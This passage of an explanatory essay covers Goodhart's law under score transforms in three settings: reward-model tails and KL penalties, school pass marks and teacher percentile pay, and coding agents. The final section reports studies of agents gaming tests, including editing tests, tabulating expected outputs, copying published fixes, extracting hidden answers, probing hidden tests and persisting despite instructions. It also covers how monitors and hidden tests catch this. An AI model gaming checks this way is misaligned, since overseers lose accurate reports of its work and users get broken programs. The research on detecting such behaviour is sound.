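 where P₀ is a probability under the base model. The terms in square brackets integrate to 1, because the integral of P₀(w(U) > s) is the average of w(U). The new model is therefore a mixture of threshold selections.
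4. Let t and t′ be two scores with t < t′. Thresholds below t have a total weight of at most e^(−(f(t′) − f(t))/β)/P₀(U ≥ t′). Since f is strictly increasing, this approaches zero as β does.

So the transform changes only how much weight each threshold gets. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest thresholds, and average V approaches the same limit as under threshold selection. If the error is independent of V and sufficiently heavy-tailed, that limit is the base model's average, even with a bounded reward. If the error is independent of V and normal, and V has no upper bound, average V grows without bound.

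The three-answer example has only three thresholds. Keeping all answers gives an average V of 0.10, keeping those that score at least 2 gives 0.98, and keeping only exploits gives −1. The table shows how the best model trained on f(U) mixes these three selections.

| β | Weight on all answers | Weight on scores of at least 2 | Weight on exploits only | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 38.9% | 0.8% | 0.43 |
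| 0.5 | 14.8% | 80.1% | 5.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% | −0.99 |

No increasing transform or choice of β can raise the average V above 0.98 here, because an average of the three values can't exceed the largest. The same limit applies to best-of-N, which also reweights answers by an increasing function of their score.

A cap avoids this outcome because it is only weakly increasing. If f is flat above a score c, no threshold above c appears in the mixture, and V ends at its average over answers that score at least c. With a cap of 2, that average is 0.98.

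At a moderate β, a bounded reward protects against very rare exploits even without ties. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than about 22,000 times as common as it was in the base model, so answers that the base model gives once in a billion times can't exceed 0.0022% of the total. This limit doesn't constrain an exploit that the base model already gives once in a thousand times.

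Bounding can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Its true objective, profit, is heavy-tailed, so clipping its rewards would penalise a large loss and a ruinous one equally. Clipping did less harm in research on Atari games, where each change in score was commonly limited to between −1 and 1.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

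To find out whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They made three kinds of measurement:

- **Random text.** They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores were roughly normal. Starling's had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the tests could not settle whether it was heavy-tailed.
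- **Ordinary answers.** Starling scored 16,000 answers of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat. These scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side.
- **Adversarial search.** A search algorithm altered tokens to find sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average reward only about 0.026 higher.

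For the same divergence, a model could instead keep only the top one in 630,000 of its ordinary answers, which would raise the reward far more. The search therefore found high scores but no way to exploit them with little divergence from the base model.

This is direct evidence about the tail of U but only indirect evidence about the error. A heavy-tailed error usually makes U heavy-tailed too, so a light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed error. But 16,000 answers provide almost no information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A finite set of texts has a highest score, so it can't strictly be heavy-tailed, and what matters in practice is how the scores behave over the range that training can reach. The result also holds only for the scale that the reward model uses. Exponentiating the same scores would make them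 heavy-tailed if they continued to follow a normal distribution further into the tail.

Light tails don't make a reward model safe either. Kwa and colleagues note that experiments by Gao and colleagues showed clear over-optimisation, which independent light-tailed errors would not produce. They think the most likely explanation is that error and V depend on each other, for example because the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse.

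A newer analysis examines this dependence by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that best-of-N first improves and then declines if both groups' scores are normal, correct answers have the higher mean, and incorrect answers have the wider spread. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

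N = e^((gap between the means)² / (2 × (gap between the standard deviations)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means, this N is about 3,000 draws if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, but only about 7 if they differ by 0.5. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer sees the decline. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory. They also estimate this N without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two normal distributions to the scores. A nonlinear monotone transform of the scores would change that estimate, but not the answers that best-of-N picks.

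### Errors that depend on the true objective

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) replaces the independence assumption with two specific forms of dependence. It also models optimisation as keeping only scores above a rising threshold, so its results are the same for U and f(U).

In their first case, V and the error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. Among answers with U above a high threshold m, the average V is approximately

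m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error, which makes this fraction positive, so V rises without limit. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold. But a + c is also the covariance between U and V, so a jointly normal proxy that lowers V when optimised is negatively correlated with V before any optimisation.

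In the second case, V has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when V is low. The average V of the selected answers falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, an outcome that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong Goodhart's law. If the errors were independent of V, the average would only return to 1.

V falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the average V among scores above 100 is about 0.0001. If the probability is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. In this model, a large error is stronger evidence of low V when large errors are rarer. The tail alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

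### Penalties that respond to rare answers

The forum post also suggests a remedy that limits how much more common any answer can become. One way to do this is with a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. It draws at random from, say, the top 10% of the base model's answers, so no answer becomes more than ten times as common as before. It uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling makes no difference. In the three-answer example, drawing from the top 10.1% gives an average V of 0.98.

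Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence. For order α > 1, it is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln of the base model's average of (π(x)/π₀(x))^α.

The power α gives much more weight to large increases in probability. In the heavy-tailed example with 1/t³, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the threshold rose from 1,000 to a million. Over the same range, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rose from 11.5 to 18.4, so making the exploits rarer and more extreme no longer reduces the penalty.

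Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence from the base model bounds the gain in reward for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept the proxy closer to the reward that stood in for V. A model can still favour a common exploit under such a penalty, and rescaling the reward changes the result. The theory of learning under a KL penalty also has a gap for heavy tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed settings to future work.

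### How much reward a KL penalty allows

If Z is finite, a best model exists and it is possible to calculate its gain exactly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that training raises the average U by

β × (the KL divergence of the new model from the base model + the divergence of the base model from the new one).

This result follows from U(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Averaging U over each model's answers and subtracting cancels Z and leaves β times the sum of the two KL divergences. The result has been presented as a correction to an older rule that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, but the older rule is exact for normally distributed rewards.

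They also show that the change in V equals the covariance, over the base model's answers, between V and e^(U/β)/Z. Someone who can measure V on a sample of those answers can therefore predict the effect of training before training the model. This prediction is unreliable if U is heavy-tailed, because a sample always gives a finite estimate of Z, even when the true value is infinite.

The same formulas show how the effect of errors grows as the penalty weakens. An answer that the proxy overrates by 1 gets an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in V is at most a constant times the standard deviation of V times the typical size of the error. The constant depends on β and can be large. In the three-answer example with f(U) and β = 0.1, it must be at least 19, because exploits are too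 rare in the base model to add much to the typical error but still dominate the trained model's answers.

Averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n if their errors are independent and average zero, because the errors tend to cancel out. But reward models trained on the same human judgements may share errors, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

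In experiments on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to the highest reward theoretically possible at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Theorems about the best model may therefore describe a more extreme result than PPO and GRPO reach. All these rewards came from reward models, so the experiments don't show how V changed.

### Stopping before V falls

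Before these results on tails, Karwowski and colleagues looked for a way to stop training early enough to keep the true reward from falling. They simulated small worlds such as grids and trees, with pairs of true and proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their explanation treats a policy's behaviour as a list of how often it takes each action in each state. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function points in a direction in the space of possible behaviours. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to change direction to keep raising the proxy, and the new direction may lower the true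 reward.

The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on that angle. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The rule prevented every fall in the simulations, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the angle unchanged, but a nonlinear transform changes it. In the three-answer example, the angle between proxy and true reward is 145 degrees with U and 109 degrees with f(U). Both exceed 90 degrees, so moving in the proxy's direction lowers V from the first step. The angle counts all three kinds of answer equally. The correlation over the base model's answers looks much better because exploits are rare among them and so get little weight.

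## School targets: pass marks, averages and ranks

In 1976 the American social scientist Donald Campbell stated that the more officials rely on a numerical indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. Goodhart's remark the year before was about a measure losing its information, and Campbell added that the activity itself gets worse.

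Campbell's example was the school achievement test. He thought such tests could be a good guide to what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but that once high scores become the purpose of teaching, the tests stop being a good guide and the teaching suffers. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with discovering the problem before Goodhart.

How teaching changes depends partly on how officials turn marks into a target. They might count the pupils who pass, average the marks, or compare pupils' ranks.

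### Three pupils and ten hours

A pass mark of 50 transforms the test score U into f(U), which is 0 for scores below 50 and 1 for scores of 50 or more. This transform is only weakly increasing, because scores of 30 and 49 both become 0, and 50 and 100 both become 1.

Suppose a school has ten spare hours of teaching and three pupils heading for marks of 30, 48 and 80. Each hour adds 1.5 marks for the weakest pupil, 1 for the middle pupil and 0.5 for the strongest.

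| Use of the ten hours | Final marks | Passes | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra teaching | 30, 48, 80 | 1 | 52.7 |
| All for the weakest pupil | 45, 48, 80 | 1 | 57.7 |
| All for the middle pupil | 30, 58, 80 | 2 | 56.0 |
| All for the strongest pupil | 30, 48, 85 | 1 | 54.3 |
| 2 for the middle pupil, 8 for the weakest | 42, 50, 80 | 2 | 57.3 |

The school gets the highest average by giving every hour to the weakest pupil. Two hours for the pupil at 48 are enough to get the most passes, and the other eight hours can't raise the count however the school spends them. If it spends those eight on the weakest pupil, its average will also be nearly the highest possible.

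But marks also depend on luck. If luck on the day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 marks, a pupil heading for exactly 50 will fail half the time, so the school has a reason to keep helping that pupil. Ten hours would raise the middle pupil's chance of passing from 34% to 95%, but the weakest pupil's from almost zero to only 16%. Giving all the hours to the middle pupil produces more expected passes than any other division.

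Averaging isn't neutral either, because it gives an extra mark the same weight for a pupil on 30 as for a pupil on 80. If the school cubed every mark before averaging, it would get the highest average by giving all ten hours to the strongest pupil, even though cubing keeps the three pupils in the same order.

For small changes, an extra hour with a pupil is worth f′(U) times the marks it adds, where f′(U) is the slope of f at that pupil's score. The slope is the same at every score when the target is an average. With a pass mark, it is zero except at the line, but because luck affects exam results, schools also have an incentive to help pupils who score near the line.

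### Borderline pupils in England and Chicago

Most pupils in England take exams called GCSEs at 16. For about two decades the government's main measure of a secondary school was the share of its pupils with at least five grades from A* to C. Schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D, because raising a D to a C could improve the school's published result, while raising an F to an E or a B to an A could not. Education researchers call this selective attention "triage".

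In 2016 the government introduced a new main measure, Progress 8. It adds up a pupil's points in eight subjects, with English and mathematics counting double, and compares the total with the national average for pupils who had similar results at age 11. An extra grade now counts for any pupil, so schools no longer get a special reward when a pupil reaches a C.

Schools could still gain by choosing subjects carefully. Many entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in computer skills that took a few days to teach and counted as much as a GCSE, until the government stopped counting it in 2018. In the same year, the government limited how negative a pupil's score could be, because a few extremely low scores could pull down a school's average. The limit is another weakly increasing transform, and it is flat for scores below the limit, so a school gains nothing from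 helping a pupil there unless the pupil rises above it.

Progress 8 is partly suspended. The government cancelled the tests for 11-year-olds in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so there are no starting scores for the pupils who took their GCSEs in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 the government announced that it would consult on changes to the measure.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, measured how pass marks affected different pupils in Chicago. The city introduced test-based accountability in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act added a similar system in 2002. Both systems placed great weight on how many pupils reached a set standard, called proficiency. The study compared pupils who took a test after it became high-stakes with similar pupils who had taken it before.

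After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. Pupils in the middle might benefit most from any extra teaching, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that teachers were aiming at the pass mark. But the standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach found signs that teachers focused on different pupils depending on its difficulty.

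### Effort follows the slope of the reward

Teachers also divide their time among tasks. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer raises the reward for a measured task, the worker puts more effort into it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, the worker puts less effort into the others, so a fixed salary can be better than a strong incentive based on an incomplete measure.

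Supporters of test-based accountability wanted schools to adopt the practices of private companies. A column on VoxEU called this ironic, because economists were then trying to explain why companies rarely base performance pay on objective measures.

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, use a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model to study coaching, such as drilling pupils on last year's questions. Let t be a teacher's hours of ordinary teaching and τ the hours of coaching. Leaving out luck and individual tutoring,

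learning = t + θτ

test score = m(t + θτ + μτ),

where m is a strictly increasing function that sets the test's scale. The number θ is below 1, because an hour of coaching produces less learning than an hour of teaching. The number μ measures how much an hour of coaching adds to the score without adding any learning.

An hour of coaching takes the teacher the same effort as an hour of teaching, so a teacher whose reward rises with the score will coach if θ + μ is greater than 1. The function m doesn't appear in this condition, so rescaling the scores can't stop teachers from coaching, but changing the questions can. Suppose θ is 0.4 and μ is 0.8. An hour of coaching then raises the score as much as 1.2 hours of teaching, but produces only 40% as much learning as one hour of teaching. If the next test contains no familiar questions and μ falls to 0.3, an hour of coaching raises the score only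 as much as 0.7 hours of teaching, so the teacher goes back to teaching.

Real coaching can be subtle. Barlevy and Neal cite a review by Brian Stecher that describes two districts where teachers stopped asking pupils to write their own texts and instead had them look for mistakes in prepared passages. Some teachers in Arizona set only mathematics problems in the format of a particular test.

The scale does affect how hard teachers work overall. Suppose e units of effort add e marks, each mark earns the teacher an amount R, and the teacher would need e²/2 in pay to make up for the effort. The teacher's best choice is e = R. If the testing agency compresses the marks to half their spread and R stays the same, the best choice falls to R/2, because each unit of effort earns half as much but is just as burdensome.

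Barlevy and Neal point out that teachers might welcome such a change. If they earn bonuses for beating the average, compressing everyone's marks leaves their average pay the same and gives them all less reason to work hard. An education authority could detect the compression only if it knew how much spread to expect from luck. The concern has some basis in experience, since several American states raised their official proficiency rates by making exams easier without properly adjusting the scoring.

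### Paying teachers by their pupils' ranks

Barlevy and Neal propose a bonus scheme that uses only ranks:

1. Compare each pupil with pupils of other teachers who began the year at the same level in a similar class.
2. Test everyone at the end of the year and work out each pupil's percentile within that group.
3. Add up the percentiles of each teacher's pupils, and pay the teacher a base salary plus a bonus proportional to the total.

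As in a rank-based search, rescaling the scores changes nothing, so teachers no longer have anything to gain by lobbying for compressed marks.

Ranks can lead to the right amount of effort, even though they don't show how much anyone has learned, because a pupil's percentile is the share of contests the pupil wins against similar pupils. Suppose two pupils start the year at the same level and their teachers work equally hard, so luck decides which pupil wins. Let h be the probability density of the difference between the two pupils' luck. If one teacher then adds a small amount d to a pupil's learning, that pupil's chance of winning rises by about h(0) × d.

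If one unit of learning is worth R to society and the prize for winning is R/h(0), the extra learning raises the teacher's expected prize by R × d, which equals its value to society. For example, if the difference in luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, h(0) is about 0.04, so if learning is worth $2 a unit, the prize should be $50.

The authority therefore still needs some cardinal information, but uses it to set the prize rather than to scale the test. To estimate h(0), Barlevy and Neal suggest giving a few extra lessons to randomly chosen pupils and measuring how much more often they then beat similar pupils.

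In the three-pupil example, each pupil would compete only with others who had started at the same level. If luck varies equally in all three groups, an extra mark improves each pupil's expected percentile by about the same amount, so the teacher has no reason to favour the pupil at 48. If luck varies more in one group, an extra mark there changes the outcome of fewer contests, so the authority has to offer a larger prize.

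The proof also requires that the contests be fair and that luck matter enough. If luck matters very little, the prize R/h(0) is small, and a teacher may do better by working less and accepting defeat. If teachers know privately how good they are compared with their rivals, all of them put in less than the ideal effort, although a larger bonus may help.

### Tests that are harder to coach for

The main practical advantage Barlevy and Neal claim for ranks is that the authority can use an entirely new test every year. To put two years' results on a common scale, a testing agency usually needs questions that appear in both tests, and teachers can coach pupils for those. A rank-based bonus only compares pupils who took the same test, so the agency can change all the questions and the format each time, which reduces μ in the model.

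The invariance applies only to changes of scale. A test with different questions may rank pupils differently, so the new questions must still cover what pupils should learn.

Ranks also can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more than they did ten years ago, because the average percentile never changes. Barlevy and Neal would measure this with a second test, given in a random sample of schools, that has no consequences for teachers. They read Campbell's law as a warning against using one measure both to reward people and to track progress.

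Unpredictable tests also have drawbacks. Manheim recommends secrecy and randomness as defences against manipulation, but warns that secrecy can make a system seem unfair and reduce trust in it.

Other problems remain however the scores are scaled. A teacher can still change pupils' answers or keep weak pupils away from the test, and Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to prevent this. The scheme also gives teachers no reason to encourage creativity or curiosity if the test doesn't measure them.

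Competition can damage cooperation too. A teacher who shares a good lesson plan with a colleague may lose money if the two teachers' pupils compete with each other. Barlevy and Neal therefore suggest that teachers should not compete with others in the same school, or that whole schools should compete as teams.

### Trials of rank-based pay

Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test of the scheme in 216 schools in western China. They randomly assigned teachers to bonuses based on their pupils' percentiles, on the class average, or on the class's average gain over the year. Percentile bonuses worked best, and pupils of different abilities benefited. Teachers in all three groups competed for rank, differing only in how the researchers measured their performance. The trial therefore supports percentiles over class averages but doesn't compare them with pass marks.

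Results elsewhere have varied, according to a summary in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023). In Uganda, percentile bonuses raised scores by 0.01 standard deviations overall, which was not statistically significant, but by 0.11 in schools that had textbooks. In Rwanda, they increased both teachers' effort and pupils' learning. But the Rwandan contract also took account of teachers' attendance, lesson planning and classroom practice, and it paid a bonus only to the top 20%, which created a new threshold.

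Mbiti and colleagues' own trial, in Tanzania, did compare percentiles with pass marks. They randomly divided 180 state schools into three groups of 60. One group received percentile bonuses, another received bonuses for each skill that a pupil mastered, and the third received none. The trial lasted two years and covered the first three grades. Both bonus groups had a budget of about $3 per pupil, and the average teacher's bonus was roughly half a month's pay.

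The skills scheme, called Levels, had several pass marks in each subject, ranging from recognising letters to reading comprehension and from counting to division. Each skill had a fixed budget, shared among the passes. If 250 pupils passed a skill with a budget of $1,000, each pass earned the teacher $4. Skills that fewer pupils mastered therefore paid more per pass. In the third grade, a pass in multiplication was worth $1.74 in the first year, against $0.33 for addition.

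Percentile bonuses rose linearly with rank. In the first year, a teacher earned $1.77 per subject for a pupil in the top 1% of a group and $0.89 for a pupil in the middle.

A simulation based on economic theory had predicted that the percentile scheme would produce more effort. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far pupils' combined scores in mathematics and Kiswahili exceeded those in the schools without bonuses.

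| Test | Levels, year 1 | Percentile, year 1 | Levels, year 2 | Percentile, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined the bonuses | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Had no effect on bonuses | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Levels was ahead by about 0.10 in the second year on the test that determined the bonuses (p = 0.097). On the other test the gap was 0.05 and could easily have been chance. That gap came entirely from Kiswahili, while in mathematics both schemes raised scores by about 0.07. The trial therefore does not support the prediction that ranks would do better, and it gives only moderate evidence that they did worse.

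The gains were roughly twice as large, or more, on the test that determined the bonuses, although the two tests covered very similar material. Mbiti and colleagues attribute this mainly to pupils trying harder when teachers encouraged them to take the test seriously. They think cheating is unlikely, because outside staff ran the test and gave pupils one of ten versions at random. Anyone who looked only at the bonus test would still have overestimated the benefit.

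By the second year, gains were similar in all five ability groups under both schemes, so levels did not leave the weakest pupils behind. Several pass marks spread the incentive over more pupils than a single pass mark does. In the three-pupil example without luck, a second pass mark at 40 would give the school a reason to spend two hours on the middle pupil and about seven on the weakest, since each would then reach a pass mark.

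Complexity might explain why percentile bonuses did no better, but the evidence for this is mixed. The organisers worked hard to explain both schemes, and compared the separate ability groups to races between runners of similar speed. Over 90% of teachers in the percentile group correctly answered a question about how ranks affected their bonuses. But the percentile group expected bonuses 18% lower than the Levels group did. A clear list of skills may also have been easier to act on than a contest against unknown teachers across the country.

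The percentile scheme was also harder to run. It needed each pupil's earlier scores, but about a fifth of pupils had none and went into a group of unknown ability. First-graders had never taken a test, so the organisers grouped them by their school's past results. Leaving out the first grade didn't change the findings much. The Levels scheme needed only one test a year and no earlier scores, which helped make it more cost-effective.

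Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) report that bonuses still improved basic reading and arithmetic in a cheaper version of the Tanzanian programme, and that the gains again did not differ consistently between stronger and weaker pupils. Teachers may need more than two years to discover every way of gaming a scheme, and Mbiti and colleagues note that their trial could not show how teachers would respond to permanent bonuses.

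## Coding agents that pass the tests by cheating

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and revise its work over many steps. Developers usually score an agent by whether its program passes a set of automated tests, or by the share of tests it passes. This score is the proxy U, and the true objective V is a program that does what the user asked.

A coding agent can pass the tests without writing a correct program. It might edit the tests, store the expected answers, find a copy of the solution or interfere with the software that calculates the score. These exploits can earn the same full marks as a correct program.

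### Why no function of the score helps

Let a be an honest solution and b an exploit.

1. If U(a) = U(b), then f(U(a)) = f(U(b)) for every function f, increasing or not, because a function has only one output for each input.
2. If U(b) > U(a), every strictly increasing f keeps b ahead. A weakly increasing f can at best make the two tie.

A function that decreases somewhere can rank b below a, for example by rejecting implausibly high scores, but it then also rejects any honest solution with the same score as b. Randomly rejecting programs based only on their scores doesn't help either. If 30% of the programs with full marks are exploits, then on average 30% of the full-mark programs that remain will be exploits too.

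To tell a and b apart, we need a second piece of information, W, such as a record of what the agent did. A rule that uses both U and W can rank a above b if W differs between them. If a and b have the same W as well as the same U, the proof applies again, and every function of U and W gives them the same score.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe in *SpecBench* a real case in which an exploit scored higher than honest work. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with tests the agents could see and run, and kept a second set of tests hidden. One task was to write a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a computer. OpenAI's agent Codex produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs of the visible tests, which passed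 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it had the higher visible score, and would have done so under any strictly increasing transform of that score.

Sometimes even the finished program doesn't show whether the agent cheated. Many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent may find the published fix and copy it. The result can be identical to an honest solution, in which case every test gives both the same result. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of such bugs, 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max came from retrieving the fix. Whether this counts as cheating depends on V. A user who wants a working program may be happy with a copied fix, but a benchmark is supposed to measure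 whether the agent can solve a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### How often agents cheat

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long software tasks, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder.

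METR found the RE-Bench cases by looking for abnormally high scores and then reading the runs. This couldn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so METR used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a monitor to flag suspicious runs for people to check. A cap on the score can therefore hide exploits from someone who looks for outliers. Each method missed some cases. On one set of runs by an older model, both methods found two cases, only the monitor found another two, and only the search for high scores found one more.

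*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions. An honest solution must then fail, so every pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge each run. GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software projects, when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On 103 shorter programming problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%.

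These rates describe what agents do when they can't pass the tests honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 145 difficult but solvable problems and made cheating easy. People reviewed every run flagged by hidden tests, a check for edited test files or any of several model judges. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on three. On nine further problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, Codex cheated on four, Gemini CLI on two and Claude Code on three.

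The rate of cheating also depends on how cheating is defined. On another 20.7% of the 145 problems, Claude Code wrote partial solutions that suited many of the tests but did not solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues call these misaligned behaviour and don't count them as reward hacking. Including them would raise Claude Code's reward hacking rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

Instructions against cheating have had very different effects. METR added various requests to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. In the results, reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. But on the short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it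 to stop and explain if a test was faulty. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to end the task and ask for human help then reduced it to 9%. This option also helps the developer distinguish reports of faulty tasks from ordinary failures.

Reports from 2026 show that the problem has continued. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of runs on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs in the study, though this is not an estimate for agents in general. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it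 analysed tried to cheat some of the time on tests of hacking skills.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, and AISI found no clear trend. The first two results are compatible because a weak agent can have a large gap without cheating, if it writes features that work separately but fail together.

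### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

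METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The agent's work is the same in every row. Only the label on some runs changes, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The third would put it far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

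Each method assumes something different about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would have failed, which understates its ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes the remaining runs are representative, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This is partly why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

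METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol's abilities in software and research were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. Rescaling the pass-or-fail results could not have settled how Sol compared with those models.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests add information about how a program behaves on inputs the agent hasn't seen. They expose stored answers very well; the fake compiler scored 0% on them. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from agents, cheating on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the honest performance but stopped only some kinds of cheating.

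*Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that a low score on hidden tests doesn't prove that an agent cheated. Gabor and colleagues found honest programs that failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. They also found three partial solutions by Claude Code that passed every hidden test. In SpecBench, deliberate exploits were rare. Most large gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from programs whose parts did not work together, such as a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

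One possible remedy is to make the visible tests more like the hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

Hidden tests can become a target in two ways. If developers repeatedly choose the version of an agent that scores best on the hidden tests, they are optimising that score even if the agent never sees a test. Agents can also look for the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal information about the hidden tests. Rogero describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

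### Review by people and models

By reading both the finished program and the record of the run, a reviewer can tell whether the agent copied a fix or wrote its own. *BenchShield* found that agents often began with honest work and exploited the tests partway through, so checking only the starting conditions or the final answer missed the exploit.

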